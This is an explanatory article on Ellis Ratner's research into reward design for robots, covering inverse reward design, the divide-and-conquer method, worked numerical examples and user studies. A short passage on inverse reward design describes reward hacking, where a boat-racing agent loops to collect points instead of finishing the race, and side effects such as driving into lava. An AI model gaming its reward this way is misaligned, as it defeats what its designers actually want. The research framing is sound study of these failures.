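# Ellis Ratner on simplifying reward design for robots

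## Who is Ellis Ratner, and what problem does reward design pose?

Ellis Ratner is a roboticist who earned a PhD from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022 and works on how robots plan their movements. Part of this work is on reward design, which means telling a robot in numbers what it should do. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) proposes that an engineer write separate instructions for each setting used to test the robot, and gives an algorithm that infers one common set from them. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, was one of Ratner's two doctoral advisers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell led the earlier paper that the algorithm builds on.

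A reward function assigns a number to each possible behaviour of a robot. Planning software searches for the behaviour with the highest number, and the robot carries it out. A person must first supply the reward function, and that person can usually recognise good behaviour on sight but has never had to put a number on it.

### Turning a wish into weights

Ratner and colleagues use the example of a robot arm in a home, moving its hand around a room with a table, a vase and a person. The arm should avoid objects, stay farther from fragile ones, and keep a comfortable distance from the person, especially their head.

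A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions that the arm goes through between start and goal. A feature is a measured property of the trajectory. The arm has four of them: the hand's closeness to the person's head, to the person's torso and to the vase, and its distance from the table. The designer attaches a weight to each feature, negative for things to avoid and positive for things worth having, and the reward is the weighted sum:

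$$R(\xi;\theta)=\theta_1\phi_1(\xi)+\dots+\theta_k\phi_k(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is the trajectory, $\phi_i(\xi)$ is the value of feature $i$, and $\theta_i$ is its weight. The hard part is choosing the weights. Someone who knows that a robot arm should not brush past a face still can't readily say how much closer to a vase the arm should pass to avoid doing so.

Suppose the designer uses only two features, closeness to the person and closeness to the vase, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer fixes the weight on the vase at −1 and tries different weights on the person. In the kitchen, the arm can pass near the person or near the vase, and the designer wants it to pass near the vase. In the living room, the designer wants the arm to take the one route that keeps moderately clear of both.

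| Room and route | Closeness to person | Closeness to vase | Reward at person weight −0.5 | At −4 | At −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, past the person | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.40 | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| Kitchen, past the vase (wanted) | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.60 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Living room, clear of both (wanted) | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.35 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| Living room, past the vase | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.60 | −1.3 | −0.9 |

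With a penalty weight of −0.5, the arm moves correctly in the living room but leans over the person in the kitchen. The designer changes the weight to −4, which fixes the problem in the kitchen, but in the living room the arm now passes very close to the vase to stay slightly farther from the person. A weight of −2 works in both rooms.

With one free weight and two rooms, anyone can find the answer in a few minutes. With four or five weights and as many rooms, each attempt means running the planner again and rechecking every room, and a fix in one room keeps undoing the work in another. Ratner and colleagues call the usual practice joint reward design, in which the designer writes one reward function that must work in all the training environments, the settings where the designer tests the reward before anyone uses the robot. Their alternative, independent reward design, lets the designer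 write a separate reward for the kitchen and for the living room.

### When the written reward is wrong

The table also shows why a designer can finish tuning and still have the wrong reward. Every person weight between −1 and −3 produces the wanted routes in both rooms. But suppose the arm must then choose between two routes through a hallway, one with a closeness of 0.5 to the person and 0.1 to the vase, and the other with a closeness of 0.3 to the person and 0.5 to the vase. It takes the first route if the person weight is −1.5 and the second if the weight is −2.5. A designer who stopped at −1.5 because both rooms looked fine would have had no reason to notice this difference.

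The true reward is the reward function that would express exactly what the designer wants. The designer knows it only implicitly, and writes down a proxy reward instead. A difference between the two is harmless as long as both lead to the same behaviour. It becomes reward misspecification when it leads to behaviour the designer does not want, which typically happens in a test environment, a setting the designer did not use when designing the proxy.

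*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) discusses two forms of the failure, both named in earlier work on AI safety. A negative side effect occurs when the designer leaves something important out of the reward. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot that drives to a target and prefers dirt paths to grass, but the robot then encounters lava. Because the engineer trained its terrain detector only on familiar ground, the detector returns a meaningless classification, the reward for crossing lava is arbitrary, and the robot may drive in. Reward hacking occurs when a behaviour collects the proxy reward without achieving what the proxy stood for. In a boat-racing game, for instance, points and victory went together while the designer was choosing the reward, but the boat then looped on the spot gathering points instead of finishing the race.

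Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider it hopeless to expect a designer to foresee every lava field and every loop, so they look for a solution in how the robot's software interprets the reward.

### Inverse reward design

Ordinary planning software treats the proxy reward as the definition of the task. Inverse reward design (IRD) treats it as evidence about the true reward, to be read together with the environment for which the designer wrote it. The method rests on a single assumption: a designer is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that the proxy produces behaviour with high true reward in the training environment. In symbols,

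$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta^*, \tilde M)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R(\xi;\theta^*)]\big)$$

where $\tilde\theta$ stands for the weights of the proxy, $\theta^*$ for the true weights and $\tilde M$ for the training environment. The expectation runs over the trajectories that the robot would follow in $\tilde M$ if it planned with the proxy. The number $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at the job. At zero every proxy is equally likely, so a proxy carries no information; at a high value the designer almost always picks one of the best.

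Bayes' rule multiplies the probability above by a prior, the probability of each possible true reward before anyone has seen the proxy. The result, once normalized, is the posterior, the probability of each true reward given the proxy. In the two-room example, a proxy weight of −2 is good evidence against a true weight of −0.5, because a designer with that true reward would have wanted a different route in the kitchen. But it barely favors a true weight of −2 over −1.5 or −2.5.

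Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand each other. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant all would have said so. The inference works only if the speaker considered the alternative. A designer who never saw lava had no reason to mention it, so the omission is not evidence of whether the designer minds lava.

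To turn the formula into a proper probability, the algorithm must compare the chosen proxy with all the others the designer might have written, and solve a planning problem for each to find out how the robot would behave. This is impossible with infinitely many possible proxies, so the algorithm uses a finite sample of them instead.

#### Lavaland

To test the method, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built Lavaland, a grid on which a simulated robot moves in four directions. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

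The experiment has four versions. In the simplest, which models a side effect, the robot has one feature for each type of terrain, including lava. No training trajectory touches lava, so the weight on lava does not affect behaviour in training, and the posterior is exactly as uncertain about that weight as the prior was. The version that models reward hacking gives the robot two sensors, each with three features. Both sensors identify the terrain correctly during training. In the test, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass, so a robot that follows the proxy literally may head for the lava because it appears to be the nearest target.

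In the remaining versions, the robot has no terrain labels. Each type of ground produces fifty noisy readings, and the proxy gives 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, with no value for lava. One version fits the proxy directly to the raw readings by linear regression on 1,000 samples of the familiar ground. The other uses a classifier to sort every cell into one of the three familiar types, then assigns the reward for that type.

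IRD combined with cautious planning kept the robot out of the lava more often than literal optimisation of the proxy did, in both the side-effect and reward-hacking cases. The results were about as good with raw readings as with ready-made terrain features. The classifier made the problem much harder for every method, because it had to give lava one of its labels and was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell a target on any given map. This matters in practice because an engineer would naturally build this kind of classifier.

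#### Planning for the worst case

The posterior alone does not keep a robot out of lava. Suppose it gives the lava weight a value of +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average is zero, and a planner that maximises expected reward will cross the lava whenever that is the shorter way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning: they draw a set of possible weights $\theta_i$ from the posterior and choose the trajectory that does best under the least favourable of them,

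$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_i\ R(\xi;\theta_i)$$

With −1 among the samples, the planner goes around.

In their trials, the planner was much more robust when it picked the least favourable weights afresh at every step than when it picked them once for the whole trajectory. This is probably because picking at every step requires only one pessimistic member in the sample for each type of terrain, whereas a single choice requires one member that is pessimistic about all types at once.

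Shifting a feature's zero point by adding a constant can also change what a worst-case planner does, though it makes no difference to a planner that maximises expected reward. If one of two actions has all its features at zero, its reward is zero under every weight, and the worst-case planner will choose it unless the other action is better under all of them. Since the zero of a scale is usually arbitrary, the planner needs a sensible reference point. The average feature values from training worked best in Lavaland, where the test maps still offered routes much like those seen in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right reference point to depend on the situation.

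They acknowledge the method's drawbacks. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, and would steer around a giant pot of gold as carefully as around lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be a better use of the posterior. The inference requires solving planning problems repeatedly, which limits it to small environments. It also assumes that at least one candidate reward is close to the true one. With linear rewards, this depends on the features. If the robot identified terrain only by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no set of weights would express what the designer wants.

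The model of the designer is also simple, since it treats mistakes as random and does not account for systematic bias. No designers took part in the Lavaland experiments. The researchers drew the proxies at random or fixed them in advance, and left studies with people for later. Ratner and colleagues ran such studies the following year, but they wanted to make the reward easier to write, whereas IRD guards against a reward that may fail in new surroundings.

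### Ratner's other research

Ratner began by working on ways to record human demonstrations. As a summer scholar in planning researcher Maxim Likhachev's group at Carnegie Mellon University, Ratner helped write software that let people steer a simulated PR2, a wheeled research robot with arms, through household tasks. *An Infrastructure for Recording User Demonstrations of Complex Tasks* (Ratner, Phillips and colleagues) gives the example of collecting ingredients from a kitchen to make a cake. *A Web-based Infrastructure for Recording User Demonstrations of Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (Ratner, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes a version of the tool that runs in a web browser and let ten people without expertise use one server at the same time. The team recruited these users through crowdsourcing sites, then used the recordings to teach a robot to grasp and scoop and to speed up its motion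 planning.

Dragan and Claire Tomlin co-chaired Ratner's doctoral committee at Berkeley. The biographical page *Anca Dragan* lists her as a co-principal investigator of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research centre that also helped fund the IRD paper. Ratner's known connection to the centre is through Dragan, and the 2018 paper lists the US Air Force's research office and Open Philanthropy as its funders.

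#### Learning rewards from a few demonstrations

In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert performs the task, and the algorithm looks for a reward function under which the expert's trajectories would be a good choice. IRD uses a written reward function as evidence instead of a demonstration. The methods are similar enough that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning as a shortcut for IRD. They let the robot plan with the proxy in the training environment, treat the resulting behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and run inverse reinforcement learning on it.

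A handful of demonstrations, like the two rooms in the table, will fit many different rewards. Researchers usually narrow the choice by picking a few features by hand. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) wanted a neural network to compute the reward directly from images, without hand-picked features, so they had it learn from other tasks first. Much of what makes a good reward in a home, such as avoiding obstacles and leaving people some room, stays the same from one task to the next.

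The algorithm uses a model in which the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward, $p(\xi)\propto\exp(R(\xi))$. For each practice task, it adjusts the network's weights by a gradient step, a small change that makes some demonstrations of the task more probable. It then checks how probable the adjusted network makes other demonstrations of the same task, and corrects the starting weights so that the next adjustment works better. After many tasks, the algorithm can get from the starting weights to a usable reward for a new task in a few steps. The starting weights act as a prior because the algorithm finds rewards that are easy to reach from them.

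Xu and colleagues tried this in two simulated worlds. In one, seen from above, the robot had to reach one object, avoid two others and prefer some kinds of ground. They tested the inferred reward on a new map with the same objects in different places, where a method that had only memorised a path would do badly. The algorithm did clearly better than the alternatives with fewer than ten demonstrations, but with about twenty or more, training a new network from scratch did just as well.

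The other world was a set of furnished houses seen through the robot's own camera. With five demonstrations, the success rate for fetching an object and carrying it somewhere rose from 42.4% with training from scratch to 52.3% in houses used in earlier training, and from 48.1% to 56.3% in new ones. The gain for simply going to a place was small, from 87.9% to 90.7% in the familiar houses. Ordinary pre-training, which looks for one network that suits all the practice tasks on average, did worse than no pre-training, with a 37.3% success rate on fetching in the familiar houses.

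Experience with other tasks helps, provided the algorithm is trained to adapt to a new one. The gains depend on new tasks resembling the old ones and on being able to predict how the robot would behave under each candidate reward. Xu and colleagues could make these predictions because they knew how their simulated worlds responded to every action.

#### From rewards to unreliable models

NASA lists Ratner as a research fellow with the topic "Robot Learning and Autonomy with Reduced Supervision Through Active Reward Design". The project summary, on NASA's page *Ellis Ratner*, warns that misspecified rewards can harm a robot or the astronauts around it, and proposes robots that ask people about the desired reward when they need to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had recommended much the same use of uncertainty instead of blanket caution.

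Ratner's dissertation, *Robot Planning and Execution with Unreliable Models* (2022), offers three methods for coping with errors in the models a robot's software uses to predict the results of its actions. Ratner starts from the premise that every such model is wrong somewhere. The dissertation acknowledges the NASA fellowship but has no chapter on reward design.

One of Ratner's methods chooses among models while the robot is working. For example, if a person grabs a robot arm and blocks a joint, the arm's original model no longer fits. Ratner's algorithm keeps a small set of candidate models, adds another only when none of them explains the sensor readings, and drops those that have become improbable. This uses less computing time than tracking every candidate throughout.

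Another method steers plans away from places where the model has failed. Ratner tested it on Astrobee, a free-flying NASA robot built for space stations. In one example, a fan that isn't in the model blows the robot off its path and into an obstacle. Learning the physics of the air current would be laborious, and it is unnecessary if the robot can go around. The algorithm records where the robot strayed from its planned path and penalises similar actions when it plans again.

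The remaining method is for robots that move around people. A robot that relies on its forecast of where someone will walk can collide with them if they do something else, but one that prepares for every physically possible movement may never get across the room. Ratner's method uses the forecast only to rule out very unlikely movements, then plans for the worst of those that remain. Risk-averse planning with an IRD posterior is similar, but the uncertainty there is about what the designer wants rather than what a passer-by will do.

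RankDBLP's publication list *Ellis Ratner* ends with a 2023 conference paper written with Tomlin and Likhachev. The Org's undated profile *Ellis Ratner* lists Ratner as currently a software engineer at Waymo, the self-driving car company. Apart from the research papers and the NASA summary, Ratner has made no known public statement on AI safety.

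## How does the divide-and-conquer method work?

Ratner and colleagues presented the method at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in Pittsburgh in June 2018. The designer tunes a reward in one training environment until the robot behaves well there, then starts over in the next. The software then infers a single reward from the $N$ environments and their $N$ proxy rewards, which usually conflict.

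The robot succeeds in an environment if it follows the trajectory with the highest true reward there. A proxy's weights therefore only need to produce that trajectory, and they can differ from the true weights $\theta^*$.

### An invented example

Suppose a robot crosses a room by one of two routes, and the cost of a route (the negative of its reward) is

$$\text{cost}=\text{length}+a\times\text{metres near the vase}+b\times\text{metres near the person}$$

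To keep the arithmetic short, $a$ can only be 0.5 or 3, and $b$ can only be 1 or 4. There are two training environments.

| Environment | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| A | length 4, with 2 m near the vase | length 6, near nothing |
| B | length 4, with 2 m near the person | length 8, near nothing |

The true weights are (3, 4), so the designer wants the robot to take the detour in both rooms. In A, the designer sets the vase weight to 3, which makes the direct route cost 10 and the detour 6. There is no person in A, so the designer leaves the other weight at 1. In B, the designer chooses (0.5, 4), which makes the direct route cost 12 and the detour 8. Each proxy leads the robot to take the detour in its own room, though neither is the true reward.

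Combining the proxies by averaging their weights, which gives (1.75, 2.5), is unreliable because half of those weights are ones the designer had no reason to think about. Averaging also fails if the designer can choose the weight on length too, because multiplying all three of a room's weights by ten would leave the robot's route unchanged but pull the average heavily towards that room's proxy.

### From a proxy to evidence

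Ratner and colleagues instead judge each proxy by the trajectory it produces. They adapt the observation model of inverse reward design (IRD):

$$P(\tilde\theta_i\mid\theta,\tilde M_i)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta R(\xi^*_{\tilde\theta_i};\theta)\big)}{Z_i(\theta)}$$

Here $\theta$ is a candidate for the true weights, and $\xi^*_{\tilde\theta_i}$ is the best trajectory in environment $\tilde M_i$ according to the proxy. The planner finds this trajectory, and the algorithm then scores it with the candidate weights. Dividing by $Z_i(\theta)$ makes the probabilities of all possible proxies add up to one.

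The original IRD model averages over the trajectories that an imperfect planner might follow, while this version uses only the best one. Hadfield-Menell restates the method in the dissertation *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and explains that this makes it possible to use faster planners when each action has only one possible result.

In room A, two of the four possible proxies lead to the direct route and two lead to the detour. Take $\beta=1$. If the true $a$ is 3, the detour is cheaper by 4, and the designer is $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely to write a proxy that leads to it. The probability of a detour proxy is then 0.982. If the true $a$ is 0.5, the direct route is cheaper by 1, and the probability of a detour proxy is only 0.269. The designer did write a detour proxy, so with equal priors the probability that $a=3$ is

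$$\frac{0.982}{0.982+0.269}\approx 0.785$$

The same calculation for room B gives 0.982 if $b=4$ and 0.119 if $b=1$, so the probability that $b=4$ is about 0.892. The evidence is stronger than in room A because a designer with $b=1$ would have lost more by sending the robot on the detour.

### What β means

The number $\beta$ is again the designer's assumed skill. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat reward design as one of many cases in which a person chooses among options and is exponentially more likely to choose those with higher reward. In reward design, the options are the proxies the designer could have written. The exponential form follows from assuming that the person settles for a choice that falls short of the best by some amount $\epsilon$ on average, and assuming as little as possible beyond that. A larger $\epsilon$ means a smaller $\beta$.

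If $\beta$ is infinite, the designer never makes a mistake, so each proxy becomes a constraint requiring its trajectory to have at least as much true reward as any other proxy's trajectory. In the example, this would rule out $a=0.5$ and $b=1$. With $\beta=2$, the probabilities of $a=3$ and $b=4$ are 0.893 and 0.982, and with $\beta=0.1$ they are 0.558 and 0.571. Doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the units of the reward also matter.

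Setting $\beta$ too high is dangerous when the designer makes a mistake. Suppose the true $b$ is 4, but the designer mistakenly writes a proxy for B that sends the robot past the person. The model gives this mistake a probability of 0.018 at $\beta=1$ and 0.0003 at $\beta=2$, so at the higher value the algorithm would almost rule out the true $b$. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves more generally that, after a poor choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises.

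Researchers still use the same model, usually with one fixed $\beta$ for everyone. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) study how to train language models from people's choices between pairs of answers. They give each choice its own $\beta$, and lower it when another language model flags the choice as probably affected by a cognitive bias.

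### Combining the environments

To combine the proxies, the algorithm multiplies their probabilities together and then by the prior:

$$P(\theta\mid\tilde\theta_{1:N},\tilde M_{1:N})\propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde\theta_i\mid\theta,\tilde M_i)$$

This simple product doesn't follow from the rules of probability alone, because the proxy for one room might depend on what the designer wrote for another. Ratner and colleagues assume that the designer produces each proxy from the true reward and the environment it is written for, independently of all other proxies and environments. They call this a reasonable simplifying assumption.

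The method assumes conditional independence, meaning that seeing the proxy for A would not help someone who already knew the true reward predict the proxy for B. The proxies can still resemble one another. For example, a designer who worries about vases will penalise closeness to them in every room that has one.

For the invented example, the product gives these probabilities:

| $a$ | $b$ | Prior | After A | After A and B |
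|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.107 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.107 | 0.192 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.393 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.393 | 0.700 |

The pair (3, 4) gets by far the highest value, although the designer never wrote it. The two pairs the designer wrote get 0.085 and 0.192.

After A alone, the probabilities for $b=1$ and $b=4$ are still equal. Both routes in A spend zero metres near the person, so $b$ is multiplied by zero and has no effect on either cost. The fact that the designer left $b=1$ in the proxy is therefore no evidence of indifference to people. Similarly, Lavaland's training maps did not determine the weight on lava. In the example, room B provides evidence about $b$ because its two routes differ in how close they come to the person.

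A feature can also be present but uninformative. If every route in a room passes equally close to the person, the person weight adds the same amount to the cost of each one, and dividing by $Z_i(\theta)$ cancels that amount.

Rooms also need something in common to complement each other fully. In both A and B, the designer weighs a danger against extra length, so the vase and person weights can be compared. If the only trade-off in one room were between the vase and the table, and the only one in another were between the person and a lamp, the designer's proxies would not determine how the vase compares with the person.

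### The normalising constant

The constant $Z_i(\theta)$ covers every proxy the designer might have written for the environment:

$$Z_i(\theta)=\int \exp\big(\beta R(\xi^*_{\tilde\theta};\theta)\big)\,d\tilde\theta$$

In the example, all the evidence about $a$ comes from $Z$. The detour in A costs 6 whether $a$ is 0.5 or 3, so the numerator of the observation model is $e^{-6}$ either way. But $Z$, a sum of four terms here, is about 0.0184 for $a=0.5$ and 0.0050 for $a=3$. It is larger for $a=0.5$ because there would then be a better route, which the designer passed over.

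Hadfield-Menell describes this as calibration. The constant measures how well the behaviour from all possible proxies would score under the candidate reward, so assigning high reward to every trajectory gives a candidate no advantage.

The number of proxies that lead to each route also matters. If only one in ten possible proxies led to the detour in A, seeing the designer choose one of them would raise the probability of $a=3$ to 0.956. If nine in ten did, the probability would be only 0.565, because a designer choosing almost at random would probably have picked one anyway.

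With real-valued weights, no formula gives this integral in general. Statisticians call such a problem doubly intractable. In *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (2012, first presented in 2006), Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay use the term because the usual sampling methods are exact only after infinitely many steps, and each step requires an infeasible calculation. In reward design, each proxy also requires a planning run.

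Ratner and colleagues therefore estimate the constant by Monte Carlo integration, which replaces an integral with an average over random samples. They draw $m$ proxies $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$, plan a trajectory for each, and compute

$$\hat Z_i(\theta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp\big(\beta R(\xi^*_{\theta_j};\theta)\big)$$

This assumes that the proxies lie in a unit hypercube, so each weight ranges over an interval of length one. The integral of a function over a region is its average value times the region's volume. A unit hypercube has a volume of one, so the integral equals the average.

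The planner needs to run only once for each sampled proxy in each environment. With five environments and 1,000 sampled proxies, that is 5,000 runs. The algorithm can store the resulting trajectories and rescore them under each new candidate reward, which takes only arithmetic.

A poor sample can still make the estimate wrong. If every sampled proxy for room A led to the detour, the estimate would be $e^{-6}$ for both values of $a$, and the designer's work in A would not help distinguish between them. In the IRD experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results when they added the candidate reward itself to the sampled proxies. A sum of exponentials is often not much larger than its largest term, and the candidate's own best trajectory supplies that term. In room A, adding the candidate $a=0.5$ would bring the missing direct route back into the sum. This requires another planning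 run for every new candidate, and the 2018 formula averages over the sampled proxies only.

### Sampling the posterior

A table can list four pairs of weights, but not every combination of a robot arm's four continuous weights, so Ratner and colleagues use the Metropolis algorithm. It samples each region of possible weights in proportion to its posterior probability. From the current weights $\theta$, the algorithm proposes a random change to $\theta'$ and compares the two posterior probabilities. If $\theta'$ is more probable, it moves there. If not, it moves with probability equal to the posterior probability of $\theta'$ divided by that of $\theta$, and otherwise stays at $\theta$.

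In the example, a proposal to go from (3, 1) to (3, 4) always succeeds, while the reverse proposal succeeds about 12% of the time. Over a long run, the algorithm spends about 70% of its steps at (3, 4).

The algorithm needs only a ratio, so any factor common to all candidates cancels, which normally makes the method convenient for distributions whose total is unknown. But $Z_i(\theta)$ differs between candidates and stays in the ratio, so the algorithm has to use the Monte Carlo estimate. Murray and colleagues warn that such approximations can give useful results but do not, in general, make the algorithm settle on the correct posterior. They offer an exact alternative that avoids computing the normalizing constant, provided the software can draw exact samples from the model. For reward design, that would mean simulating a designer who chooses among all possible proxies with exactly the right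 probabilities.

The difficulty comes from asking people for a whole reward function. *CRED* (2026) also uses a Metropolis algorithm to find a posterior over reward weights, but it asks people to choose among a few trajectories, so the normalising constant is a short sum over those trajectories.

### Planning in a new room

The robot now has a large set of plausible rewards and needs one plan. Ratner and colleagues choose the trajectory with the highest expected reward under the posterior:

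$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[R(\xi;\theta)\big]$$

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is the same as averaging the sampled weights and planning once with the average. In the example, the posterior means are $a\approx2.46$ and $b\approx3.68$.

Suppose the robot enters a new room where the direct route has length 4 and passes 1 m near the vase and 1 m near the person, while the detour has length 9.5 and avoids both.

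| Weights used | $a$ | $b$ | Cost of direct route | Cost of detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3 | 4 | 11 | 9.5 | detour |
| Posterior mean | 2.46 | 3.68 | 10.14 | 9.5 | detour |
| Simple average of the proxies | 1.75 | 2.5 | 8.25 | 9.5 | direct |
| Posterior mean from A only | 2.46 | 2.5 | 8.96 | 9.5 | direct |
| Posterior mean from B only | 1.75 | 3.68 | 9.43 | 9.5 | direct |

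The simple average sends the robot past the vase and the person. The posterior mean leads to the same choice as the true reward, but only with the evidence from both rooms. If $\beta$ is 0.1, however, the algorithm treats the designer's proxies as such weak evidence that the posterior means are only about 1.89 and 2.71, and the robot takes the direct route even though both proxies were faultless.

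Planning with the mean is simple, but it ignores how uncertain the posterior is, and Ratner and colleagues mention risk-averse planning as an alternative.

### The two baselines

Ratner and colleagues compare their method with two versions of joint reward design. In the nominal version, the robot directly optimises the designer's single reward in new environments. This is the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to adopt the method.

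Comparing independent design with nominal joint design leaves a confound because two things change at once. In independent design, the designer works on one environment at a time, and the software treats the written rewards as evidence about the true reward. If independent design did better, the software's inference alone might be responsible.

The second baseline, IRD-augmented joint design, therefore adds the inference to joint design. The designer still writes a single proxy $\tilde\theta$ for all the environments, but the algorithm computes a posterior from it and the robot plans with the posterior mean. The observation model is

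$$P(\tilde\theta\mid\theta,\tilde M_{1:N})\propto\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde\theta\mid\theta,\tilde M_i)$$

This treats the designer as having chosen the same proxy in every environment. It is a simplification, because the formula counts one decision about a reward for five rooms as five decisions. Hadfield-Menell describes the result as, in effect, ordinary IRD applied to a single planning problem in which the robot is equally likely to start in any of the training environments.

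In the invented example, a designer working jointly would have to find (3, 4), the only pair that produces the detour in both rooms. The augmented baseline would then compute the same posterior as independent design, because the trajectories are the same. With only four pairs to try, finding (3, 4) is no harder than writing the two separate proxies. But with more weights and rooms, people may settle for a joint reward that gets some rooms wrong, and the inference would then start from worse trajectories.

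## What did the user studies find?

Ratner and colleagues ran two main studies, one in a grid world and one with a simulated robot arm, to test whether dividing the work helps in practice. They ran three more grid-world studies to look for conditions under which the advantage disappears. Every participant designed rewards both with and without dividing the work.

The researchers chose a true reward, kept it hidden, and showed participants the trajectory it produced in each training environment. Participants had to find weights that reproduced that trajectory, so they did not have to decide what the robot should do. Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could calculate regret, which is how much true reward was lost by following the designed or inferred reward instead.

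This setup also guaranteed that at least one set of weights would work in every room. Designers in practice have no such guarantee, because there may be no single set of weights that produces what they want in five different rooms. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge that supplying the trajectory is a limitation, but they did it so that participants' different ideas of a well-done task would not affect the comparison.

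### The grid world

For the first study, the researchers recruited 30 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The simulated robot crossed a grid, moving to any of the eight neighbouring squares. Each square's colour showed which of five terrains it was. Participants set the weights with sliders and compared the robot's current path with the desired one.

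There were five training environments, each with a different mix of colours, and none contained all five colours. Ratner and colleagues chose them to resemble real robotics, where a self-driving car, for example, rarely encounters every kind of weather, traffic and road in one place. Participants saw one environment at a time in independent design and all five together in joint design. The researchers then measured regret on 100 new, randomly generated environments.

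Participants also rated six statements about each process, including whether it was easy, fast or frustrating, and whether they had gone back and forth a lot between slider values. The answers were consistent enough to average into one rating from 1 to 7, with a mean of 2.35 for joint design and 5.49 for independent design. Independent design also took less time and led to lower regret.

Every participant did independent design first. Ratner and colleagues think this may have slightly disadvantaged independent design, since participants had already practiced on the same five environments by the time they did the joint task. But participants may also have been tired or bored by then, which would have hurt joint design. The study can't separate these effects because the order was the same for everyone.

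### The simulated arm

The second study had 60 participants from the same marketplace and used a simulation of the Jaco, a robot arm with seven joints. Each environment had a different arrangement of a table, a vase and a person. Participants used sliders to weight the four features described earlier. A pilot had shown strong learning effects, so this time the researchers varied which process came first.

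The table gives the test results for both studies, all of which favour independent design. $F$ measures the difference between the two processes relative to the unexplained variation in the results. $p$ is the probability of a difference at least this large if the process had no effect.

| Measure | Grid world | Simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| Design time | F = 4.61, p = .04 | F = 10.97, p < .01 |
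| Regret, compared with nominal joint design | F = 10.32, p < .01 | F = 38.66, p < .0001 |
| Regret, compared with IRD-augmented joint design | F = 15.33, p < .001 | F = 54.68, p < .0001 |
| Ease of use | F = 33.63, p < .0001 | F = 40.76, p < .0001 |

The time saved in the grid world is the weakest result. The arm study gives stronger evidence on every measure, and because the order of its conditions varied, practice or tiredness is unlikely to explain the advantage.

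Across the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time on average, led to 69.8% less regret and raised the ease rating by 84.6%. The grid-world ratings rose by about 134%, so the increase in the arm study must have been well below 84.6%. The time figure covers only the participants' work, not the planning runs that the software needs to combine their rewards.

In the grid world, adding IRD inference to joint design reduced its regret, but independent design still did better. Both used the same inference, so the remaining difference must come from the rewards participants wrote. People working on all five environments at once probably settled more often for a reward that was wrong for some of them.

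The study did not involve moving a physical arm. Ratner and colleagues expect their method to be useful where planning or testing on hardware is slow, because it should need fewer rounds of tuning. But their evidence on the number of rounds is indirect, because they measured total time and asked participants to rate the statement that a process "took fewer runs".

### Why some rooms are harder than others

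To vary the difficulty of the task, Ratner and colleagues used the feasible reward set, which contains all reward functions that produce the desired trajectory $\xi$ in an environment $M$:

$$\mathcal F_\epsilon(M,\xi)=\{\theta : d(\xi,\xi^*_\theta)\le\epsilon\}$$

Here $\xi^*_\theta$ is the best trajectory under the weights $\theta$, $d$ is the distance between two trajectories, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. In the grid world the tolerance was zero, so the trajectories had to match exactly.

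In the earlier kitchen and living room example, the kitchen's feasible set contains every person weight below −1, and the living room's contains every weight above −3. An independent designer can pick any weight from each set, such as −4 for the kitchen and −0.5 for the living room. A joint designer needs one weight that is in both sets, between −3 and −1.

The researchers generated many sets of five environments and sorted them into four categories by whether the feasible sets were large or small on average and whether their intersection was large or small. They picked one set of environments at random from each category and gave it to 20 participants, 80 in all.

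In independent design, people spent less time on environments with larger feasible sets (p < .0001), as the researchers expected. They also expected a larger intersection to make joint design faster. For joint design times alone, the effect was in the expected direction but weak (p = .11). They call this partial support, though it misses the usual threshold of .05. In an analysis of both processes together, a larger intersection significantly reduced the time (p < .01).

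Small feasible sets and small intersections took more work but led to lower regret. In the kitchen example, this could happen if a different kitchen required a person weight below −2.5. The intersection would shrink to the range between −3 and −2.5, and a joint designer would have to search longer for it. But every weight in that range would send the arm the same way through the hallway, which was not true of the original range.

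A small feasible set is informative for the same reason. When few rewards produce the desired trajectory, a reward that does is more likely to be close to the true one.

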